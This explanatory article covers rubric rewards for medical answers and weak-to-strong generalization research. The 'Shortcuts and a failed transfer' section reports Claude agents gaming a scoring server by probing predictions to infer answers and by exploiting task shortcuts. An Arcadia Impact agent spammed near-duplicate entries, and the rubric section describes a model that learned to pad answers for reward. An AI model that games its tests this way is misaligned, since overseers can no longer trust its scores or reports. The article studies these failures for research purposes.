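A fact-checker can count the errors in an answer, but can't determine from fact-checking alone how many irrelevant remarks are as bad as one error. Wu, Hu and colleagues chose the weight on each quality themselves and showed how much the weights affected the answers. Lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer. By the reward models' own estimates, the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of text without relevance errors fell from 64% to 43%. They present the adjustable weights as an advantage because developers can adapt a model to different users, but this helps only if somebody knows what those users should get.

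In HealthBench, points determine how much each criterion counts relative to the others in the same conversation. Each conversation's score is a percentage of its own maximum, so a medical emergency and a question about vitamins count equally toward the average. Specialists such as cardiologists and nutritionists have no special authority to change this weighting.

Better weights may not be enough, because if a program adds up the points, a model can make up for missing something important by doing several easy things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from an automatically generated dataset. A judge model then scored its answers for coverage, using HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and for appropriateness, using a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral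 clearly.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

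Training on the sum raised coverage and halved appropriateness. Small edits to the untrained model's answers show why. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

The paper's remedy is to put related criteria into groups and award a group's points only if the answer meets all of them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad s_k = \prod_{i \in k} q_i$$

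Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the group's total points, ignoring minus signs. In the calf example, same-day care, the ambulance warning and not recommending massage could form one group worth 26 points, and the other two criteria would form a group worth 7. The answer that leaves out same-day care then drops from 60% to 7/33, or 21%. An answer that contains only the correct urgent advice rises from 72% to 26/33, or 79%.

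Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording. Having the judge give one rating for the whole list worked equally well, which suggests that the loss comes from scoring and rewarding each criterion separately. But a single rating leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge model, where no expert can inspect it.

All these rewards made the model's answers less appropriate than before training. Training it to imitate the dataset's example answers worked much better, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and coverage of about 35, although its scores on two multiple-choice exams each fell by around five points. The authors use this result to show that the data did not cause the rewards' poor results. It also suggests that a developer who has good example answers should try imitation before building a more elaborate reward.

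### Qualities that no criterion names

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on summed points replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion required that the answer not bury the referral in text, but the training rubrics had no such rule. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) had earlier noticed the same kind of reversal and attributed it to failures that rubrics don't mention.

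One response is to name the failures in the marking scheme. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each rewritten group ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a drop no larger than the typical variation between training runs. A clause also helps only if its author anticipated the failure.

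Penalising length is simpler. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 cases described in *InclusionMed* (2026), adjusts its scores for answer length. This is sensible for comparing models, but making answers 42% shorter in training restored almost none of the lost appropriateness.

Experts can also write better criteria if they first look at how models respond. The experts who worked with Mehta and colleagues read several responses to each prompt and put the user's intention into their own words before writing any criteria. If someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish, a rubric based only on the request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

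The most useful precaution may be to keep some of the experts' criteria out of training. In the fever experiment, the withheld criteria showed the decline while the score on the criteria used in training was still rising. Withheld criteria can reveal only problems that an expert thought to write down, so it also helps to have people compare answers without a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used models instead of people for that comparison, and two judge models from different developers preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs.

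## One weak teacher and a stronger student

Experts who write marking criteria have to anticipate how an answer can go wrong. Another approach relies on skills the student already has. A large language model may have learned to recognise a false statement or a good chess move before anyone labels an example for it. The labels then only have to show the model which question to answer, rather than teach it the skill, so labels with many mistakes may be good enough.

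Suppose a student learns from a thousand true-or-false labels, 30% of which are wrong. If the wrong ones are scattered at random, no simple rule explains them, while the rule "say whether the statement is true" fits the other 70%. A student that learns this rule will be more accurate than its labels. This is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger student trained only on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. But if the wrong labels are exactly the ones on medical statements, a rule with an exception for medicine fits every label, and the student may learn the exception.

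### Small models teaching GPT-4

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude. For each task, they trained a small model on half of the correctly labelled examples and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model on those labels.

They turned 22 language datasets into two-option questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. They also used chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and the comparisons of chatbot responses that OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Almost all the students outperformed their teachers, but the share of the gap to ground-truth training that they closed (PGR) varied a lot.

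| Task | PGR with ordinary training | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when teacher and student were close in size | Fell |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stayed low |

The reward-modelling result is the most worrying, because RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

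A positive PGR doesn't prove that the labels helped, because it compares the student with its teacher and not with the same model before training. On chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The effect also appears outside OpenAI's models. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models on 25 datasets. Every model was nearly perfect on four of them, and PGR was above zero on the other 21.

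Burns and colleagues also tried closing the gap in smaller steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. This helped on chess, but only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. On reward modelling, PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without data on which responses people preferred.

### Letting the student disagree

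The biggest improvement came from a change to the loss. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it disagrees with the teacher. The confidence loss also rewards the student for being sure of its own answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat{f})$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w$ is the teacher's, and $\hat{f}$ is $f$ rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits its target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero, so at first the student learns only from the teacher. It rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students.

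Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the student gives it 30%, which rounds to 0, or "no". With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the student's target probability for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 20%. Training therefore makes the student more certain of "no", although the teacher's answer was "yes".

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made smaller students slightly worse. This makes sense because the method reinforces the student's answers whether or not they are right, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher. The method also needs a cut-off for rounding, which Burns and colleagues set so that half the answers in each batch counted as yes. That rule is practical only when there are few options and their frequencies are roughly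 known.

The researchers named two differences between their experiments and people supervising a superhuman model that may each make the results look too good. One is pretraining leakage. GPT-4 had probably read many human answers to similar questions, which may have made the right answers easy to draw out. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any text it has read.

A small experiment with images suggests that leakage isn't the whole explanation. AlexNet, an early image classifier that was 56.6% accurate, labelled pictures for a stronger model that had learned from unlabelled images. The student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, which gives a PGR of 0.42.

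The other difference is imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so copying a human supervisor's mistakes may be easy for them. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of a small language model.

### How a student filters out mistakes

In Li and Cai's formulas, a student can be more accurate than its labels by filtering out errors it can't represent. A large network can represent almost any error, so something else has to keep it from copying them, such as learning some patterns much faster than others.

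Imagine that house prices depend only on size. The teacher captures 90% of the effect of size but also believes, wrongly, in a complicated effect of the street name. In one simple kind of network, after training for time $t$ the student has picked up a share

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of each pattern in the teacher's labels, where $\psi$ is the speed at which it learns that pattern. Let the speed be 1 for size and 0.01 for street names. Error in the table is the average squared error, on a scale where a student that has learned nothing scores 1.

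| Training time | Effect of size (truth: 1) | Effect of street name (truth: 0) | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The teacher's error is 0.10. A student that stops training at time 5 has learned nearly everything useful in the labels and almost none of their errors, so its error is about a tenth of the teacher's. If it never stops training, it becomes a copy of the teacher.

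Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse this process in random-feature networks, which train only the weights on the outputs of a fixed, random first layer. On the same scale, the student's error is at best the square of the teacher's, as when 0.10 becomes 0.01 in the example. They find that a well-chosen stopping time can achieve this when the truth consists of patterns of one level of complexity. When the truth combines simple and complex patterns, the best stopping time may differ between them, and the improvement can be smaller.

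Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, can have the same effect as stopping early, and so can a limited supply of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student with the same capacity as its teacher, trained without regularisation or early stopping. The student can still beat the teacher if it gets an intermediate number of labels. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it also learns the teacher's noise. They point out that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in language models, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

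Burns and colleagues saw signs of the same process. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling, but finding that moment required the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long, and its argument does not depend on a particular stopping time.

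### When the student cannot improve on the teacher

Early stopping can't help if the teacher has learned nothing useful. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, if the teacher has too few units to capture any of the target pattern, the student also has a large error, no matter when its training stops.

A less obvious limit applies to very good teachers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, ask whether a student can improve the scaling law, the rate at which error falls as the teacher gets more correctly labelled data. They use random-feature networks with a ridge penalty, a form of regularisation that discourages large weights. The lowest achievable error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of correct labels the teacher learned from and

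$$\gamma = \frac{2a\,\min(r,1)}{1 + 2a\,\min(r,1)}$$

Here $a$ describes how quickly the network's features decline in strength, and $r$ is higher when the truth depends mainly on the strong features. If $a$ is 1.5 and $r$ is 0.5, then $\gamma$ is 0.6, and ten times as much data cuts the error by about three-quarters.

This best rate is the same for the teacher and the student. If the teacher already has the ideal size and penalty, no student trained on its labels can improve the rate, however large. The student could still have a somewhat lower error, because the result concerns only how fast the error falls.

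A badly tuned teacher leaves the student more room to improve on it. If the teacher's penalty is too weak, it fits the noise in its training data, and in extreme cases more data doesn't reduce its error at all. A well-regularised student can then reduce its error at the best possible rate. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable student can always improve the scaling law when noise dominates the teacher's error, but only sometimes when the error comes mainly from the teacher being too rigid.

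In their model, a student can improve the rate only if the teacher is effectively more flexible than the student. The words "weak" and "strong" fit this oddly, because the student's advantage is being more restrained.

Oliveira and Paquette's teacher is also optimally trained, yet its student can greatly outperform it. The two results are compatible because this teacher has unlimited data but a small, fixed number of units, while the ideal teacher in the other paper can be as large as necessary. So a student can make up for a teacher that is too small or badly regularised, but it can't extract more from the teacher's data than an ideal teacher would.

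### Nine Claude agents search for a method

Burns and colleagues left much of the gap open, especially in judging chatbot responses. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to close the gap. The researchers chose this problem partly because PGR gives every proposed method a single score.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Their main task was to say which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The training data came from two human preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test questions came from these and two other benchmarks.

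Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours. Each had a vague starting direction and could propose ideas, train models and share code and findings with the others. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and their work cost about 18,000 US dollars in total.

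Without starting directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions, and made much less progress.

The comparison with human researchers is uneven because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had more time. The 0.23 is a fair score for the earlier methods, but it doesn't measure what two researchers could have invented in 800 hours.

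Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, adjusting the methods' settings but not their components. The tasks were to judge whether answers to maths problems were correct and whether computer code was correct. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before any fine-tuning, which were much poorer on code.

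### One method step by step

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One that scored 0.78 uses expectation-maximisation, as Dawid and Skene's method does. In the agents' version, the student's own predictions help to show when the teacher is wrong.

1. Before any training, the strong model says which response it prefers, for each pair. It does this with several wordings of the prompt and with the responses in both orders, and the method records how strongly it leans each way.
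2. The method notes four things about each pair: how confident the teacher is, which way the strong model leans on average, how much that leaning changes with the wording and order, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these, it estimates how reliable the teacher is on pairs of that kind. It has no correct answers, so it looks for the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
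4. It combines the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning, using Bayes' rule, to get a new probability that each response is better. It then adjusts how sharp these probabilities are.
5. It trains the student on the new probabilities, re-estimates the teacher's reliability with the help of the student's predictions, and updates the probabilities again. It does this twice.

Suppose the teacher prefers response A, while the strong model gives A only a 30% chance of being better. On pairs like this one, the teacher chooses A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is. The new probability for A is

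$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = 43\%$$

so the method now slightly favours B. If the teacher were more reliable on such pairs, choosing A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% when B is, the probability would be 79% and the teacher's label would stand.

Like Dawid and Skene's method, it works poorly when errors are correlated, for example if both models prefer long answers.

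### Shortcuts and a failed transfer

The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could raise their scores without finding a better method. Some trained the same model with many random starting values, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next. Others worked out the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

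Limiting submissions didn't solve the problem. Wen and colleagues found that agents planned their submissions more carefully, unless the limit was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours.

The maths and code tasks had other shortcuts. On maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had probably written them and found that some groups were right more often. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts. They used these tasks only to test methods the agents had developed on chat responses, and Anthropic reports that it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

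Testing on a different set of questions doesn't always expose a shortcut, because some of the maths and code shortcuts worked on the harder test questions too. The 0.97 is also the best of many scores on a test the agents could consult repeatedly, so it may be somewhat inflated. The results on maths and code are better evidence that the best method works, since the agents had not developed it on those tasks.

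Wen and colleagues also tried the expectation-maximisation method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the company's training system and data on which responses were more helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary for general readers calls the method tested here the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. The method with a PGR of 0.97 has therefore yet to be tested at this scale.

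They think the method failed because the strong model's initial preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked it only to choose A or B in a single token, and suspect that letting it reason first might have produced a clearer signal. This is plausible, because when the preferences from the first step are weak, the method has little to weigh against the teacher's label. But they acknowledge that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, which would make such failures common.

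Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), agents worked on ten other problems, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated tests. According to the paper, its results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

The problem with scores has come up elsewhere. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the organisation Arcadia Impact describes three projects in which groups of Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. In one, an agent decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping one would score well by luck. In the most successful project, every agent quickly reached the maximum score, and the agents then devised harder tests of their own.

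### Learning to predict the supervisor

A student can fit its teacher's labels by predicting what is true or by predicting how the teacher would label each example. Training rewards the second strategy more because it also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fits the labels perfectly is a copy of its teacher, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) is zero. If the supervisors are people, the result could be a superhuman model whose answers repeat what they already believe.

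In the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, the students often agreed with their teachers more than the teachers agreed with the truth, so they must have copied some of the teachers' mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss reduced copying further.

This is encouraging only if the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict. To vary how predictable the mistakes were, Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers for a set of science questions. Some teachers used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it did little better than they did. Others were just as accurate but made their mistakes at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Li and Cai's formulas allow for such a difference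 between students of equally accurate teachers.

The paper's most extreme test added the teacher's opinion to each question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the teacher's labels by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still helped on several tasks.

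In real training, the question wouldn't normally include the supervisor's opinion. But a model that has read billions of pages of human writing may be able to guess it almost as easily. Specialists could be especially predictable outside their own fields. If a cardiologist blames the heart for every case of breathlessness, a capable student could learn that habit from a few dozen labels.

The student's confidence won't necessarily reveal its mistakes. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studied four ways of training a strong model on a weak one's judgements, using data on helpful and harmless responses, and found that the strong model can be confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots. The paper suggests watching how much the strong model's confidence varies as an early warning, and checking separately whether errors come from the weak model or arise where the weak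 model was unsure.

The Anthropic study doesn't settle the objection either, because its student had no particular reason to be good at predicting a small Qwen model. Burns and colleagues suggested a closer test, in which third graders, aged about eight or nine, supervise the strongest available models. These models have been trained on a lot of text about what children believe, so they could copy their supervisors' mistakes.

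## Several specialised weak teachers and one stronger student

A student with one weak teacher can only use its own knowledge to notice the teacher's mistakes. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, gave the student several teachers, each specialised in one part of the task. They wanted to help in the hardest case, where the teacher is much weaker than the student. In their tests with a single teacher, the image classifier AlexNet, the student recovered less and less of the gap to ground-truth training as they trained the teacher less.

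The teachers form a hierarchy. A generalist at the top covers every class of image. Below it are two specialists with half the classes each, then four with a quarter each, then eight. A plain vote works badly with specialists, and training a separate model to route the images would require correct answers. Liu and Alahi therefore let the student's own predictions do the routing:

1. Train the student on the generalist's labels.
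2. Have every specialist on the next level label every image.
3. For each image, pick the specialist whose answer best matches the student's current prediction.
4. Discard labels that fail two consistency checks.
5. Train the student on the remaining labels, then go down a level and repeat from step 2.

In step 3, the chosen specialist is

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \; p(z \mid x)\; p(\hat{y} \mid x, z)$$

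where $x$ is the image and $\hat{y}$ is the student's prediction. The first factor is the chance that the image belongs to specialist $z$'s field, which can simply be equal for all of them. The second is the probability that specialist $z$ gives to the student's answer. Like Dawid and Skene's method, this alternates between guessing whom to trust and updating the answers.

The student then trains on the specialist's label instead of its own prediction. This is useful when the student can recognise the field but not the exact class.

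For each specialist, the consistency checks use an extra copy of the student trained on that specialist's labels. The copy's prediction has to agree with the specialist's label, and the main student's prediction has to agree with the copy's. In the experiments, agreement meant a match within the top three classes.

### Two photos of sled dogs

Suppose a photo shows a malamute, a sled dog that looks much like a husky, and the two specialists cover dogs and vehicles. After learning from the generalist, the student predicts "husky". The dog specialist gives "malamute" 60% and "husky" 30%, while the vehicle specialist gives "husky" almost no probability. The dog specialist is therefore the better match, so the student finds the right teacher despite predicting the wrong breed. The dog specialist's label is "malamute", which passes both checks if it is also among the top guesses of the student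 and its copy.

Suppose the photo shows a dog sled with a husky in front, and the correct class is "dog sled", which belongs to the vehicle specialist. The student again predicts "husky", so the photo goes to the dog specialist, which can name only dogs. If it answers "malamute", a copy trained on its labels will probably agree, and the main student already favours a similar dog. The wrong label passes both checks, and training on it makes the student more confident that the correct class is a dog. If the specialist had answered "poodle", the checks would probably have removed the label. The checks are good at catching odd labels, but not wrong labels that are close to the student's own prediction.

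### Results on ImageNet and DomainNet

Liu and Alahi first used the vision test from OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, which is based on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The teachers were based on AlexNet, and the student was DINOv2, a much stronger network. They trained only the last layer of each network. They trained the student on 40,000 images and tested it on another 10,000.

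With perfect assignment, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. When the student chose the specialists itself, the improvement was about two-thirds as large, or roughly 10 points over the three doublings from one teacher to eight.

Some of this improvement comes from making the classification task easier. Each of the eight specialists covers 125 classes, so picking a specialist rules out the other 875. When the student picks the specialist, the better labels partly reflect what the student already knew.

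With eight specialists and both checks, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the generalist alone. The second test, DomainNet, has the same kinds of object in six styles, such as sketches, paintings and photographs. Liu and Alahi first used two specialists covering three styles each, then six covering one style each. With six specialists and both checks, PGR rose by 17% when the teachers gave a single class and by 14% when they gave probabilities.

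These gains came partly from adding specialists, which helped on its own, and partly from discarding labels, which improved results further in every setting. On DomainNet, going from two specialists to six helped most when the checks were in use, perhaps because more teachers provide more evidence about which labels are bad. But the specialists were always compared with one generalist, so the results don't show whether they are better than the same number of ordinary teachers.

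### A retest on unfamiliar data

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on that question. They studied teachers who label data unlike the data they learned from, as a radiologist might when a hospital buys a different scanner. This can be a serious problem with a single teacher. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur and noise, the student did worse than its AlexNet teacher.

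They then compared several methods, including co-supervised learning and their own, RAVEN, which learns how much weight to give each teacher. Three tests used wildlife photos from new camera locations, tissue slides from a new hospital and satellite images from a different period. The fourth used ImageNet, with no such change. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

| | Wildlife | Tissue | Satellite | ImageNet |
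|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average teacher | 43.8% | 66.9% | 26.2% | 54.9% |
| Student of one teacher | 46.8% | 67.8% | 25.7% | 66.8% |
| Student of three equally weighted teachers | 49.4% | 72.2% | 27.5% | 67.1% |
| Co-supervised learning, 5 or 7 teachers | 49.8% | 70.0% | 28.7% | 68.6% |
| RAVEN, 5 or 7 teachers | 55.5% | 73.5% | 31.9% | 68.4% |
| Student trained on ground truth | 94.8% | 97.9% | 59.7% | 74.5% |

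Co-supervised learning did best on ImageNet, although a single teacher with OpenAI's confidence loss came within 0.3 points of it. On the unfamiliar data, it usually beat a single teacher. But it averaged about the same there as three ordinary teachers with equal weights (49.5% against 49.7%), so having several teachers helped, while specialising them had no measurable benefit.

The method also did poorly when Jeon and colleagues tried eight other pairings of teacher and student models. Its average PGR was lower than that of ordinary single-teacher training in all eight, and negative in three.

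The retest differed slightly from the original method. Jeon and colleagues describe a version in which the student picks the specialist that agrees with it most, but they mention no step for discarding labels. Discarding labels had helped in every original test, so the retest may understate how well the method works.

The specialists were also a poor fit for the task. Each learned from a subset of camera locations, hospitals or time periods, but the student needed labels for new ones, so there was no right specialist to find. Each specialist had seen less data than a generalist would have.

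### Learning how much to trust each teacher

RAVEN starts with the examples on which all the teachers agree and trains the student on those, with equal weights. It then uses every example and adjusts the student and the teachers' weights in turn. The loss is

$$L = \text{CE}\Big(f, \sum_i \theta_i f_i\Big) = \sum_i \theta_i\, C_i$$

where $f$ is the student's prediction, $f_i$ is teacher $i$'s, and the weights $\theta_i$ add up to 1. $C_i$ measures how far teacher $i$'s labels are from the student's predictions on average. With the student held fixed, the loss falls when weight moves to the teacher with the lowest $C_i$, which is the one most like the student.

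It isn't obvious that the teacher the student favours should be the best one. Starting with examples the teachers agree on helps, because an untrained student might otherwise favour whichever teacher happened to match its first guesses. Jeon and colleagues' explanation also assumes that the teachers' average answer resembles the best teacher's answer, which would be false if most of the teachers shared a mistake that the best one avoided. In their experiments, the most accurate teacher usually got the highest weight.

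RAVEN is better at finding a good teacher than at combining several. With three teachers, it averaged 52.0% on the three unfamiliar datasets. A student trained only on the best of the three, chosen using the correct answers, averaged 51.7%. Matching that student without the answers is useful, but using three teachers was hardly better than using the best one alone.

With one weight per teacher, RAVEN can't route questions to the right specialist either. If the cardiologist and the oncologist are equally accurate overall, RAVEN has no basis for giving the cardiologist more weight on questions about hearts. Jeon and colleagues tried giving each teacher a separate weight for every example, which should allow routing, but average accuracy fell from 52.0% to 50.1%. They suspect that so many weights are too hard to learn.

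Most of their teachers differed only in the random numbers that started their training. In one experiment, they instead trained the teachers on separate locations, hospitals or periods, and used such specialists in every multi-teacher method. The teachers averaged 47.4%. Co-supervised learning also reached 47.4%, equal weights reached 49.4% and RAVEN reached 51.2%.

Liu and Alahi had tested their method only on images, and Jeon and colleagues extended it to text. On product reviews by unfamiliar writers, co-supervised learning raised the PGR for one pair of Llama models to 45%, from 11% with a single teacher. It made little difference for a similar pair of Qwen models, where the PGR was 28%, compared with 30% for a single teacher. RAVEN reached 75% with the Llama pair and 86% with the Qwen pair.

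### Combining language models token by token

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, train teachers to make up for each other's mistakes. They adapt AdaBoost, an older method that trains classifiers one after another and has each concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Their version does this for each token of an answer:

1. Train a small language model on questions with known answers.
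2. Find the tokens it gets wrong, and train another copy with more emphasis on those. Repeat this for up to five models.
3. Give each model a voting weight based on its errors.
4. On a new question, have every model predict the next token. Average their probabilities using the weights, draw a token from the result and add it to the answer. All the models then continue from the same text.
5. For multiple-choice questions, take the option that best fits the finished answer as the label.
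6. Train the student on these labels and on the questions with known answers.

The voting weight of model $t$ is

$$\alpha_t = \log\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t} + \log\frac{\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}{1-\epsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is its error rate, with the emphasised tokens counting for more, and $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is the small model's error rate before this training. Suppose $\epsilon_{\text{pre}}$ is 60%. A model with an error rate of 50% then gets a weight of 0.41, and one with 40% gets 0.81, or twice the vote. If a new model is no better than the original, the procedure stops.

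The main teachers were copies of Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. The tests were ARC (school science), QuaRTz (questions about how one quantity affects another) and Math-MC. In the rows marked "hard", the known answers covered only easy questions, and the student was tested on hard ones.

| Test | One teacher | Combined teachers | Student, known answers only | Student of one teacher | Student of combined teachers | Ceiling |
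|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| QuaRTz | 81.3% | 85.2% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| Math-MC | 61.7% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 65.9% |
| ARC, hard | 43.0% | 45.8% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 51.2% |
| QuaRTz, hard | 81.0% | 82.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

The student of the combined teachers came close to the ceiling on the first three tests, but the known answers had helped it. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between a student with only the known answers and the ceiling was closed by adding the teachers' labels. On those three tests, the combined teachers' labels closed 71% to 87% of the gap, while a single teacher's labels closed at most 28%. On hard questions, the combined teachers' labels closed 64% of the gap on QuaRTz but only 22% on ARC, where the single teacher's labels closed none of it.

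The single teacher in this comparison is the first model in the series, which may not be the best. The table also gives no margins of error, and some of the differences are only one or two points.

When Agrawal and colleagues gave five 3B models equal votes instead of weighted ones, accuracy on QuaRTz fell to 76.0%, from 81.3% for one model. EnsemW2S always needs questions with known answers to set the weights, while co-supervised learning does not. The EnsemW2S teachers also don't specialise in different subjects, because they are copies of one model trained on different parts of the same material.

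### A maths specialist and a coding specialist

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses teachers that are closer to real specialists. One copy of a four-billion-parameter model was trained on maths and another on programming, and together they taught an eight-billion-parameter model.

If the student simply copied a small specialist, it could pick up the small model's general weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues instead measure what the specialist's training changed and apply that change to the student's starting model:

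$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{student}} + \sum_k \alpha_k \left(z_k^{\text{after}} - z_k^{\text{before}}\right)$$

Each $z$ is a list of scores for the possible next tokens, and $\alpha_k$ sets the influence of specialist $k$. Suppose the student's starting model scores two possible next steps in a solution at 2.0 and 2.5. If maths training raised the small model's score for the first step from 1.0 to 2.0 and left its score for the second unchanged, the target scores are 3.0 and 2.5, so the student learns to prefer the first step. Setting $\alpha_k$ to 1 for one specialist and 0 for the other routes a question to a single teacher.

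| | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| Specialist in that subject | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| Student copying both specialists directly | 46.5% | 59.5% |
| Student learning both specialists' changes | 52.1% | 61.1% |

The student did better than the maths specialist and almost as well as the programming specialist. Students that learned from only one specialist scored 51.8% in maths and 60.9% in programming, so learning both skills together did not lower performance in either.

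These teachers were "weak" only in size. The maths specialist was far better at maths than the untrained student because it was trained on problems with checkable answers. Maths problems are also easy to tell from programming tasks. The experiment is good evidence that one student can absorb several specialists' skills, but the specialists first had to learn those skills from ground truth.

### Why teachers who differ from the student help more

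Co-supervised learning and RAVEN both favour the teacher that agrees most with the student. This may waste some of the teachers' knowledge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students gain more from teachers whose mistakes differ from their own.

Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers measure agreement beyond that level:

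$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

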